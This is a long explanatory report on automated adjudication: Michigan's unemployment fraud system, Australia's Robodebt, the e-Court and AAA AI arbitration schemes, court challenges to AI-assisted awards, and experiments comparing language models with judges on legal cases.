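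The person now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Letters went to the addresses on file, but many people had moved. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that it would raise most debts without hearing from the person.

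Robodebt was less automatic than its name suggests. The online system worked so badly that the department hired large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, but they could not change the averaging rule. Averaging still played a part in roughly half to two-thirds of the debts calculated from mid-2017 onwards, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

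#### The debts and the inquiry

In May 2020 the Australian government announced that it would repay about 470,000 debts. According to the news site The New Daily (2023), it had wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, a figure that probably includes people who received a demand but never paid.

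The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had known of the legal problem from the start. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not comply with that law. The same year, the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, tested the accuracy of averaging directly by comparing averaged debts with manually calculated ones. Just over 95 percent differed, though some differences may have been small, and the department went ahead anyway. The proposal that reached the cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

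Two mothers told the commission about sons who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. The commission was confident that these were not the only such deaths.

### Why the right to appeal did not stop either scheme

A rule that averages wages harms everyone whose income is uneven until somebody changes it, while a clerk who mistypes a wage harms only one person. An appeal system that handles one case at a time is badly suited to finding this kind of systematic error.

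Few of the people affected appealed. Michigan's final review overturned about 44,000 fraud findings that nobody had challenged. Those who did appeal faced a backlog of all unemployment appeals that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). A claimants' representative told the station that people took time off work and travelled to hearings, only to learn that the case had been dismissed. A dismissal cleared the claimant but did not change the software.

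In Australia, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal made about 545 rulings between 2016 and 2022 on whether averaging could support a debt, or about one for every 700 people who wrongly paid. Other people may have appealed on different grounds or persuaded the department to back down, so the true rate of challenge was probably higher, but still very low.

#### 431 rulings that changed nothing

People who reached the tribunal usually won on this point. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 rulings that questioned averaging and around 114 that accepted it. Kyrou, a judge who was then the tribunal's president, confirms that none of the 431 was published. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, partly to protect privacy. The department had not arranged this, but it benefited, because an appeal to the second level would normally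 have produced a public ruling.

The most important case came before Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. He asked the department to explain the legal basis for averaging and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply did not address whether averaging was lawful. On March 8, 2017, Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The department's lawyers found no legal error in the ruling, and the department did not appeal. It still kept averaging other people's income, on the grounds that tribunal members disagreed, but did not tell them about the rulings it had lost.

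The department also let the other adverse rulings stand. In May 2018 a lawyer advised against pursuing one challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". According to the Attorney-General's Department, officials dropped an appeal already under way in that case.

Some failures were unintentional. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that she had never read Carney's ruling and that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, and software could have sorted them by subject. The department had no system for detecting that the same objection kept succeeding.

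The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes a 2021 Federal Court judgment, which found that the government could have avoided the hardship by either following the rulings or appealing them. An appeal would have risked a binding defeat, but if the department was right, it would have settled the matter in its favour.

#### Can appeals be made to reveal a pattern?

*Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, an American law review article, argues that courts that hear many appeals from one agency can identify entrenched problems and press the agency to fix them. Robodebt is consistent with this, but it shows that a high volume of appeals is not enough to get a problem fixed. Tribunal members saw the same defect hundreds of times, but mostly in private and one case at a time, and nobody with power over the scheme had to respond to the cases as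 a whole.

Australia has since tried to fill these gaps with a new tribunal, which opened in October 2024. The tribunal must publish rulings with significant legal conclusions, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. It can also compel an agency to attend a hearing, and a senior panel can issue guidance that most other members must consider in similar cases. Kyrou thinks these powers would have forced the government to confront the problems with Robodebt by March 2017. He concedes that the department could have settled the test case to avoid a ruling, but the president could still have alerted ministers.

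These powers do not oblige an agency to apply a ruling in one case to other people's cases. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated debts under another method of spreading income. Two months later the department announced it would follow its own reading of the law. The department may have had good arguments, and this time it disagreed publicly. But the Ombudsman found that none of the four agencies it examined had a public strategy for learning from tribunal decisions.

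### How long it took to expose them

Public institutions did expose both schemes. The times in brackets run from the start of each one:

| | Michigan | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2013 | 2015 (pilots) |
| Agency stops the practice | August 2015 (nearly 2 years) | November 2019 (about 4 years) |
| Official finding against it | State auditor, February 2016 (over 2 years) | Federal Court, November 2019 (about 4 years) |
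| Full review or inquiry ends | August 2017 (nearly 4 years) | July 2023 (about 8 years) |
| Latest class settlement approved | January 2024 (over 10 years) | June 2026 (about 11 years) |

Michigan's auditor reported six months after the agency had stopped letting the computer decide, so the audit documented the damage but did not end it. Australia's Ombudsman started investigating early, in January 2017, but this outside check failed. Officials withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, later gave it to him with a false explanation, and assured him that the scheme was lawful. Ministers then cited his report to defend the scheme.

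Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato sued in the Federal Court in 2019, and their cases led the government to stop raising debts solely by averaging, which 431 tribunal rulings had not achieved. The department recalculated Masterton's debt within days of her claim, and the government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging in both cases. But the litigation forced it to seek an opinion from its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General. That opinion, dated September 24, led the government to end the practice on November 19, two years and eight months after Carney's ruling and nearly five years after the first legal advice.

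The inquiry later obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. No marketplace's refund decisions are known to have received that much scrutiny. The inquiry established the facts but could not punish anyone. According to The New Daily (2025), the class action's new settlement also dropped the claim that officials had abused their office, so no court will decide whether they knowingly broke the law.

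Under an earlier settlement, the government paid about 112 million dollars in 2022. The new one adds 475 million dollars in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), an average of 3,800 dollars each. That is about a third of the number who had wrongly paid, although the two groups may not match exactly. Anyone who did not register in time gets nothing from the new fund. The notices went out by post, email, text message or the government's online inbox, some of the same channels that had failed to reach people the first time. Services Australia expects fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

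## Private arbitration by software, from e-Court to the AAA

Michigan and Australia could take the money they claimed from people's tax refunds without asking a court, but a private arbitrator has no such power. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to be bound by the decision of a private decision-maker, called an award. Two organisations have built this process around software. The Dutch foundation e-Court handled consumer debts until public courts stopped enforcing its awards in 2018. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit, has offered an AI adjudicator that drafts awards for a person to approve.

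### Contract, award and court

An arbitrator's power comes from consent, often given in a contract clause. If the painter's standard contract requires disputes to go to arbitration and her customer signs it, he generally can't insist on a judge later, even if he never read the clause. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, explains in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 essentially requires American courts to enforce such agreements and the resulting awards according to their terms.

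The courts will not decide the case again. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that a court can set an award aside only if the arbitrator exceeded his powers, committed misconduct or showed bias. Judges generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning. If the arbitrator misreads the contract and gives the painter nothing, the mistake will probably stand. In British Columbia, a judge could at least correct the tribunal's error of law in a small claim.

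If the customer refuses to pay the award, the painter must ask a court to turn it into a judgment or allow its enforcement. The court's review is usually brief, but it gives the state a chance to refuse.

### e-Court and the Dutch health insurers

e-Court started around 2010 and changed its procedure often. Within about two years it was on the eighth version of its rules, according to Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site. The public judiciary's council had objected as soon as it launched that a private body should not use the words "court", "judge" and "judgment", because they might confuse people.

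Most of its work was debt collection. In a 2018 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the minister for legal protection explained that creditors mainly went to e-Court for a ruling they could enforce. They included health insurers and clients of collection firms. GGN (2018), a collection firm that used e-Court, compared the cost of an enforceable ruling:

| Size of the debt | Public court | e-Court, before VAT |
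|---|---|---|
| Under €500 | €117 | €85 |
| €501 to €5,000 | €470 | €85 |

Using e-Court saved a creditor only about 14 euros on a small debt but more than 360 euros on a larger one, with 21 percent VAT included. e-Court also operated online, while the public courts had repeatedly delayed their own digital system.

Debtors consented through the small print. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2018) noted in questions to the minister that nearly all health insurers had added digital arbitration to their policies at the turn of the year. Dutch residents must have health insurance, so someone who disliked the clause could hardly avoid it by changing insurer. Consumers had a month to choose a public court instead, but as with Utah's 14-day deadline, this helped only people who read and understood the letter.

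#### How much the software decided

After the summons, a debtor could send in evidence online. Critics called e-Court a "robot judge", but it is unclear how much of each ruling its software produced. Members of parliament asked to what extent e-Court used an algorithm. Investico, a group of investigative journalists, instead described friendly lawyers handling tens of thousands of debt cases a year. Both descriptions could be true if software prepared the rulings and lawyers approved them.

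Most debt cases go undefended, and whether a lawyer or a program decides those may matter less than it seems. A lawyer who approves hundreds of undefended claims checks much the same things as a program would, unless the lawyer also looks for unfair contract terms or inflated charges. Published rulings would have shown whether anyone at e-Court did so.

#### The objections and the defence

In January 2018 Investico published its findings, titled "Vonnis te koop" ("Judgment for sale"). According to the findings, as quoted by Straetus, another collection firm, e-Court did not publish its rulings, and nobody could find out who its arbitrators were. Experts and public judges told the journalists that the procedure broke European human rights and consumer law on many points.

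According to the journal article *e-Court*, Frits Bakker, who chaired the public judiciary's council, argued in September 2017 that a robot judge could work quickly and cheaply and that most lawsuits could be handled automatically in future. Four months later he joined the criticism of e-Court, accusing it of being a robot judge, lacking impartiality and transparency, and unlawfully denying people access to a public court. His change of mind makes some sense because e-Court answered to almost nobody, whereas a public court would have to answer for its robot judge.

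Health insurers defended e-Court to the minister as a cheaper and more accessible way to settle disputes, though not all of them sent it cases. Their customers could also choose to take a dispute to the insurance industry's complaints body. The minister generally favoured fast, affordable alternatives to court, but he told the Tweede Kamer that e-Court had refused to tell him how many cases it handled. A public court could not have withheld its caseload from him, but e-Court said the number was commercially sensitive and would confirm only that it had grown since 2015.

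#### How the courts stopped it

After the outcry, the courts would no longer grant permission to enforce e-Court's awards until the Supreme Court had approved the procedure. Without that permission, bailiffs could not act on the awards, so collection firms had no reason to pay 85 euros for one.

The Dutch courts thus had a power over e-Court that no court has over eBay's refunds, since eBay already controls the payment. But they were slow to use it, and had permitted enforcement while e-Court was growing. The difference in 2018 was the publicity. In a later letter to the Tweede Kamer (2018), the minister discussed whether the courts' summary check, which came only after the ruling, protected consumers well enough. Judges disagreed about how far this check should go. A judge who sees one unopposed award at a time is in much the same position as the Australian tribunal members who each saw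 a few Robodebt cases.

Refusing enforcement did not make the public courts cheaper. *Incassozaken*, a September 2018 report on debt cases by the Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak), included sections on digital filing and on why bailiffs and repeat players preferred to settle debts elsewhere. At GGN's prices, a creditor owed 600 euros again had to spend 470 euros to get an enforceable ruling, a cost that Dutch courts usually pass on to the losing debtor.

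### The AAA's AI arbitrator, step by step

The AAA's system began with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents without a hearing. According to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, and experienced arbitrators and construction lawyers helped refine it. In May 2026 the system took claims of up to $25,000. It runs on OpenAI's models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*.

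The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require the claimant to pay $2,500 to cover the AAA's fee and the human arbitrator's pay. That is 10 percent of the largest claim allowed in May and more than six times what the painter's customer owes her, so the service suits a subcontractor owed $20,000 better than it suits the painter.

Suppose she has grown her business and a building firm disputes a 20,000-dollar invoice. She files online, and the firm has 10 business days to agree to the AI process. If it does not, the AAA refunds her fee, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if their contract provides for it. Silence does not commit the firm to the AI process, though it might have committed a Dutch patient to e-Court. Once the firm has agreed, the case continues even if the firm submits nothing more.

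The painter and the firm then submit their arguments and evidence in turn. The rest of the work passes back and forth between the software and people:

| Step | Who does it | Can the parties see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of claims, evidence and law | AI | Yes, and they can correct them |
| Summary of the whole case, with a timeline | AI | Yes, and they can comment |
| Key issues for decision | AI prepares them, the arbitrator edits | They see an earlier summary |
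| Analysis of the issues | AI, with feedback from the arbitrator | No |
| Draft award | AI | No |
| Final award | Arbitrator revises and signs | Yes |

The parties' check is the best part of the design. If the software confuses the invoice date with the date the job finished, the painter can point it out before anyone decides the case. A losing party in British Columbia or Beijing usually finds such a mistake only in the decision. But the check covers only what the parties submitted, so it may not reveal a question that nobody asked, as in British Columbia's strata case. Without a hearing, the arbitrator also cannot watch a witness answer.

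The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says on its *AI Arbitrator* page that a human always decides the outcome. Under its rules, however, the parties consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and finalises. One observer reports that judges in Shenzhen form a view before the language model drafts their reasons, whereas the AAA's arbitrator has already read the software's analysis when the draft arrives. Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that arbitrators could rely on such drafts and end up validating decisions instead of making them.

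The arbitrator must issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The arbitrator may rewrite any part of the draft, but a thorough rewrite takes time, and the service is presumably cheaper partly because it saves arbitrators time.

#### What happens after a wrong award

The losing party has 10 business days to ask the arbitrator to fix clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator cannot reconsider the decision itself. The arbitrator can correct an award of 2,000 dollars that is missing a digit, but not one that overlooked the clause entitling the painter to 20,000. The parties can avoid being bound by such a mistake if they agree at the start that the award will be only advisory.

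Anyone who suspects that the arbitrator simply signed the AI's draft will find it hard to prove, because the parties never see the draft. They also agree not to call the arbitrator or the staff of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) as witnesses, and the AAA decides which stored documents are too confidential to release. *AI Arbitrator* (2025), an AAA leaflet, makes the human arbitrator responsible for catching the AI's errors, yet under the rules nobody can hold him liable for missing one. The committee that oversees the system is a weak forum in Bovens's terms, because it belongs to the organisation it is supposed to question.

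#### Savings estimated before the first award

The AAA advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 percent and cases that finish 20 to 25 percent faster, both by its own estimates. In a leaflet from October 2025, before the launch, it attributed savings of at least 35 percent and the same gain in speed to "early testing". The system had still not issued an award in March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so the figures did not come from finished cases.

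The AAA's projections of speed are also hard to reconcile. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports that the AAA expects a typical case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 percent, or about twice the advertised one. The rules allow the parties 40 business days for the response and three rounds of submissions, and the arbitrator another five for the award. That adds up to nine weeks, not counting time for comments on the summaries. A case can finish in 30 days only if the parties file well before their deadlines, because much of the time goes to people gathering documents and writing arguments.

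Uptake seems to have been very low. Quinn Emanuel attributes the lack of awards partly to the need for both sides to agree. A party that expects to lose has little reason to choose a faster process, and some lawyers may not want to be the first to try it. For comparison, the American Arbitration Association reports receiving 580,000 cases of all kinds in 2025.

No later count of awards appears to be public, nor does any figure on how often arbitrators change a draft or its result. The law firm Travers Smith suggests parties would want to know whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. The AAA could publish the totals without naming anyone. It could also give a random sample of files from finished cases to arbitrators who had not seen the drafts, then compare their awards with the signed ones.

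The AAA has nevertheless widened the programme to include commercial disputes that arbitrators can decide from documents alone. In May it planned to add disputes between health insurers and medical providers next, and it expects eventually to reach consumer and employment cases, in which usually only one side is a repeat player.

### Does a company that arbitrates often have an edge?

Arbitrators earn money when parties choose them. A bank that arbitrates 200 cases a year can remember who ruled against it, while its customer may never arbitrate again. Arbitrators may therefore favor the party that can hire them again.

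The most detailed test is *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), in which the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined roughly 9,000 disputes between American investors and their brokerage firms. Investors must arbitrate these disputes, so the study does not mix people who chose arbitration with people who had no choice. Both sides receive the same randomly generated list of arbitrators, strike some names and rank the rest.

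Some arbitrators consistently favoured the industry and others the customers. Although the lists of candidates were random, industry-friendly arbitrators were 40 percent more likely to be selected than consumer-friendly ones.

An invented example shows how a fair list can produce this result. A list has ten arbitrators, five friendly to each side, and each party may strike four. The firm knows the arbitrators and strikes four who favour customers, leaving one who favours customers and five who favour the industry. The customer knows nothing about any of the ten, so he strikes four at random. The arbitrator is then chosen at random from the names neither side struck, and the chance that he favours the industry is five in six. No arbitrator has done anything improper, and the customer had the same rights as the firm.

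Egan, Matvos and Seru also argue that competition for cases pushes every arbitrator toward the industry, and that consumers would do better if both sides had less say in choosing arbitrators. That conclusion rests partly on an economic model rather than an experiment. Their label doesn't measure accuracy, since an arbitrator who awards customers less than his colleagues do may be right more often. The 40 percent figure also may not apply to disputes over phone bills, which tend to involve less money and fewer lawyers than disputes with brokers.

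David Horton and Andrea Cann Chandrasekher studied 4,839 consumer cases filed with the AAA in *After the Revolution* (2015), and found that the companies with the most cases did particularly well. This is weaker evidence of bias, because large companies would win more often before a neutral arbitrator too. They can afford better lawyers, know the procedure and can settle the claims they expect to lose.

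#### What a standard AI arbitrator would change

If the same software drafted every award, a company could no longer look for a friendly drafter, and no drafter's career would depend on the next appointment. The AAA also has its AI pick the human arbitrator from its roster, which removes the ranking and striking that Egan, Matvos and Seru blame.

Under the rules, however, a party may object to the arbitrator for bias, lack of diligence or another legal reason, and the AAA "will remove" the arbitrator and the AI will appoint someone else. The rules set no limit on objections and do not expressly require the AAA to find that one is justified. A company with a file on every arbitrator could use objections to remove arbitrators it disliked, while its opponent would not know whom to object to. The AAA could close the gap in its rules by ruling on each objection or allowing each side only one.

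Repeat players could also choose when to use the software. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision based on the AI arbitrator's reasoning. Suppose a contractor has 100 disputes and would win 50 before an ordinary arbitrator and 50 under the AI process, but the two would disagree in 20 cases, ten each way. A contractor that could predict every result would accept the AI process in the ten cases it would win only there, and refuse it in the ten it would win only before an ordinary arbitrator. It would win 60 cases instead of 50, even though neither process was biased.

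In practice the advantage would be smaller, because the other side must also agree and the simulator uses only one party's documents. Anyone can use the tool, and a small firm might use it to learn that its claim is weak before paying 2,500 dollars. But a company with 100 disputes can learn by comparing the simulations with real results, which a firm with one dispute cannot do.

If companies influenced who wrote the past awards used to train the software, it could repeat the resulting bias in every case. Gorer points out that awards are often confidential, so outsiders can't check which ones were used for training. The danger is limited in construction, where both sides may be experienced, and greater in consumer disputes.

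The company would still choose the provider, because it writes the contract. A bank choosing between two AI arbitrators would have an obvious reason to name in its terms the one that awarded consumers slightly less. Providers have depended on creditors before. In July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general sued the National Arbitration Forum, which handled large numbers of credit card debt cases, over undisclosed financial ties to the debt collection industry. The Forum agreed within days to stop taking consumer cases. Replacing its arbitrators with software would not have removed those ties.

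A standard AI arbitrator would therefore move much of the problem from the choice of a person to the choice of a provider. A slant in the provider's system would affect every case, but it would also be easier to detect. Testers could submit the same invented dispute a thousand times, swap which side is the company, and count the results. Nobody can test a human arbitrator this way, because the arbitrator would recognize the repeated dispute. The test would be useful to consumers only if someone outside the provider could run it and publish the results.

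### Awards that an arbitrator may have written with AI

Parties at the AAA know that software will draft their award, but in two other cases the losing side accused the arbitrator of using AI without telling anyone.

#### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia, a consumer, had a dispute with Valve, the company behind the computer game marketplace Steam. An arbitrator supplied by the AAA heard his case together with those of 22 others. The hearing took ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. The arbitrator ruled for Valve in a 29-page award on January 7, 2025, 15 days after the last written argument, a period that included the holidays.

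LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, he alleged that it contained facts that were not in the record, such as facts about the game platform Roblox, and that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip. His lawyers asked ChatGPT whether AI had written the award, and it answered that AI probably had. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) gives the lawyers' use of that answer as one reason to call the claim "iffy". A chatbot's guess about who wrote a text is poor evidence. Facts from outside the record would be a more serious fault, but a person working in a hurry can introduce those too.

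The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 without reaching the question, because the dispute raised no issue of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 needed to bring it to federal court on other grounds. Law360's case page for *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* showed no later development as of June 2026. Most people who lost before the AAA's AI arbitrator under its $25,000 limit would face the same obstacle. They would generally have to go to a state court, which could easily cost more than they had lost.

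#### The Quebec award with five invented sources

Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award over AI-generated reasoning. A clinic claimed 1,225,000 Canadian dollars from a public health authority. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the clinic had missed a 90-day deadline. His award cited a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier award, none of which existed.

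On April 22, 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award and ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator. The judge compared AI to a law clerk, who may help while the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasoning, and did not forbid arbitrators to use it. Whether an award survives depends on how serious the failing was and how it affected the process and the result. An award may stand if the AI's part was "minimal or peripheral", but in this case the invented sources were the only legal authorities behind the decision.

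Jeanniot gave Global Arbitration Review a different account. He said he had written the award himself and only afterwards asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. The judge, without expert evidence, concluded on the balance of probabilities that Jeanniot had delegated his power to decide. If Jeanniot's account is true, the case is about an unchecked draft rather than a dispute decided by software. Annulment is still defensible on that account, since the losing clinic received reasons it could not verify.

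Other courts might not follow Quebec. Horton doubts that a made-up citation alone would be enough to overturn an award in the United States. Mayer Brown explains that in England the losing party would have to show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently without the mistake. French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, so a court there could annul an award if software had in effect decided the case.

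All of these tests depend on someone noticing that an arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. The clinic could look up the citations and find that the sources did not exist. After the ruling, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asked how anyone could detect overreliance on AI without such glaring errors. As models invent fewer sources, an arbitrator could leave more of the decision to them with less evidence of having done so. The AAA's process could provide better evidence, since the draft could be compared with the signed award, but the parties cannot see the draft. As of May 2026, no court had ruled on whether an award from the process was enforceable.

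California's senate took a stricter line in January 2026 when it passed SB 574, which would bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, and the AAA opposed the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) reported that the ban was still in the bill as it neared enactment. A process in which the AI makes a "preliminary decision" could fall under such a ban, although the AAA would no doubt answer that its arbitrators make the actual decision. Horton warns that a state ban might also conflict with the federal act, which protects arbitration agreements from state rules that interfere with their basic features.

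## How well AI models decide cases and what states allow

The Quebec court annulled an award because it believed the arbitrator had let software decide the case. How much a losing party should worry about that depends partly on how well software decides cases. Researchers have tested this by giving language models cases that judges had decided in earlier experiments. The best models chose the legally expected answer more often than the judges did, but legal scholars disagree about whether that makes the models better judges.

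### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 American federal judges. Each judge decided a simulated appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding war crimes by supplying the army that committed them. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help at the crimes.

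Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier ruling that required this proof, which favoured overturning the conviction, and others received one that did not, which favoured upholding it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal. His later behaviour should not affect the legal question, although a judge might see remorse as a clue to what he had intended.

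The same experiment with 91 law students gave a second comparison. Posner and Saran then ran each of the four versions 25 times on GPT-4o, OpenAI's most advanced model when they began. The differences they report imply these shares of upheld convictions:

| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
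| Sympathetic | Overturning | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Overturning | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges differ most from the others in the first row, where most of them let off a sympathetic defendant despite the precedent. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so any of their figures could have changed a lot if two or three judges had decided differently.

Like the students, GPT-4o responded to precedent and largely ignored sympathy. But when precedent favoured overturning the conviction, it still upheld the conviction about three times in four. This was not necessarily a mistake, because the precedent was not binding. Posner and Saran suspect that the model leaned toward upholding because most real appeals fail.

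Asking GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court had been right changed its answers. It then disagreed with the conviction much more often when precedent favoured overturning it, and the defendant's character also began to affect its judgment. A court could therefore get a different answer by asking the model whether to uphold a ruling than by asking whether the ruling was correct.

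Other instructions made less difference. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, it mentioned the general's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to look beyond legal doctrine to the practical effects of its ruling, it gave policy reasons for the same result.

GPT-4o was more reliable than the judges in one respect. Three of the 31 judges voted to overturn the conviction but gave reasons for upholding it, and GPT-4o never contradicted itself in this way. But the judges had only an hour, and in a real court a clerk or colleague might have caught the mistake.

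Posner and Saran repeated the test on newer models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In 12 of 14 repeats, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Some models, such as Llama 4 Scout, did respond to how sympathetic the defendant was. Posner and Saran think this may be because these models read the whole file, while GPT-4o had worked partly from summaries. That explanation doesn't fit their design well, because they had summarised only the trial judgment and the precedent. GPT-4o received the documents describing the defendant's character in full.

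### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

A war crimes appeal is unlike most judges' work, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026) turned to a more ordinary case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

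The answer depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a fixed rule, under which the court applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a flexible standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. They varied the court, the place of the accident and which of the two people was more sympathetic, which made eight versions of the case. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times on GPT-5 and also tested other models:

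| Who decided | Decisions that matched the expected law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5 does not seem to have memorised the answers. When Posner and Saran asked it where the materials came from, it could not identify the source and sometimes wrongly named the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. But the 200 correct runs cover only eight versions of one question. They are good evidence that GPT-5 can apply this doctrine to facts a court has already established, but they don't show much about how it would handle a dispute over peeling paint.

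GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the state where both people lived, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. Its score therefore resembles the result of guessing. An AI adjudicator with this fault would choose the wrong law in every such case in Wyoming, yet it would get a perfect score if tested only on South Dakota cases.

The judges' 52 percent combines results under two different legal tests. Giving each version equal weight, they chose the expected law about 77 percent of the time under Wyoming's rule and 45 percent under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran doubt that all of the South Dakota departures were mistakes, because the standard also tells judges to consider where the injury and the careless driving took place. One judge made arguably reasonable use of that flexibility, choosing Kansas law because the friends had rented the car and had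 the accident there, and the victim had spent a long time in hospital there.

Wyoming's rule leaves much less room for argument, so it is the fairer test of accuracy. GPT-5 still did better than the judges under that rule, but by about 23 percentage points rather than 48. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

### Is strict rule-following a strength?

Some of the judges' departures followed a pattern of not applying the Kansas cap. Only 31 percent of the judges applied it, although the expected law required it in 46 percent of their cases. They had read a gruesome account of the victim's injuries, and some may have thought it unjust to cut her compensation by two-thirds.

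Legal scholars call strict adherence to the rules formalism. Its defenders want court rulings to be predictable, and they fear that judges who depart from the law for good reasons will also do so for bad ones. Legal realists answer that judges have always softened rules that produce unjust results, and that this helps the law develop and keeps the public's trust. The Kansas cap is a good example for the realists. A formalist judge would have applied it until 2019, when the state's Supreme Court struck it down as unconstitutional, after the experiment with judges had taken place.

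Posner and Saran describe a study of bail in New York that supports the formalists. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee, but many also considered how serious the crime was. Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that a statistical model could reduce jailing by 41.9 percent without any increase in crime. But bail decisions are unusually easy to check because the defendant either returns to court or does not, whereas nobody can later observe whether a customer should have paid for a badly finished wall.

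Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals in the war crimes case, because it decided as the students did and few people think students judge better than professionals. But students may lack a judge's practical sense and still read a precedent more carefully in a one-hour exercise, which weakens this argument. The comparison shows only whom the model resembled on one task, and Posner and Saran concede that there is no objective standard for saying who decided the case better.

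A small claim can raise the same problem. Suppose the painter's contract says the customer must approve extra work in writing. The customer asks her by phone to paint the hallway too, thanks her when she finishes, and then refuses to pay because he never signed anything. A strict reader of the contract would give her nothing, but many judges would look for a legal way to make him pay.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments on this kind of conflict, covering about 50,000 decisions. The experiments compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the rule against fairness, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to give reasons changed little. Their decisions also varied less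 than people's, so two painters with the same claim would be more likely to get the same answer from a model.

If newer models behave the same way, whoever writes the instructions for an AI adjudicator will decide in advance a question that judges now weigh case by case. One sentence in a prompt could determine whether thousands of people recover money for work that nobody approved in writing. A government using such a system should publish its instructions and let outsiders challenge them, as it would with a regulation.

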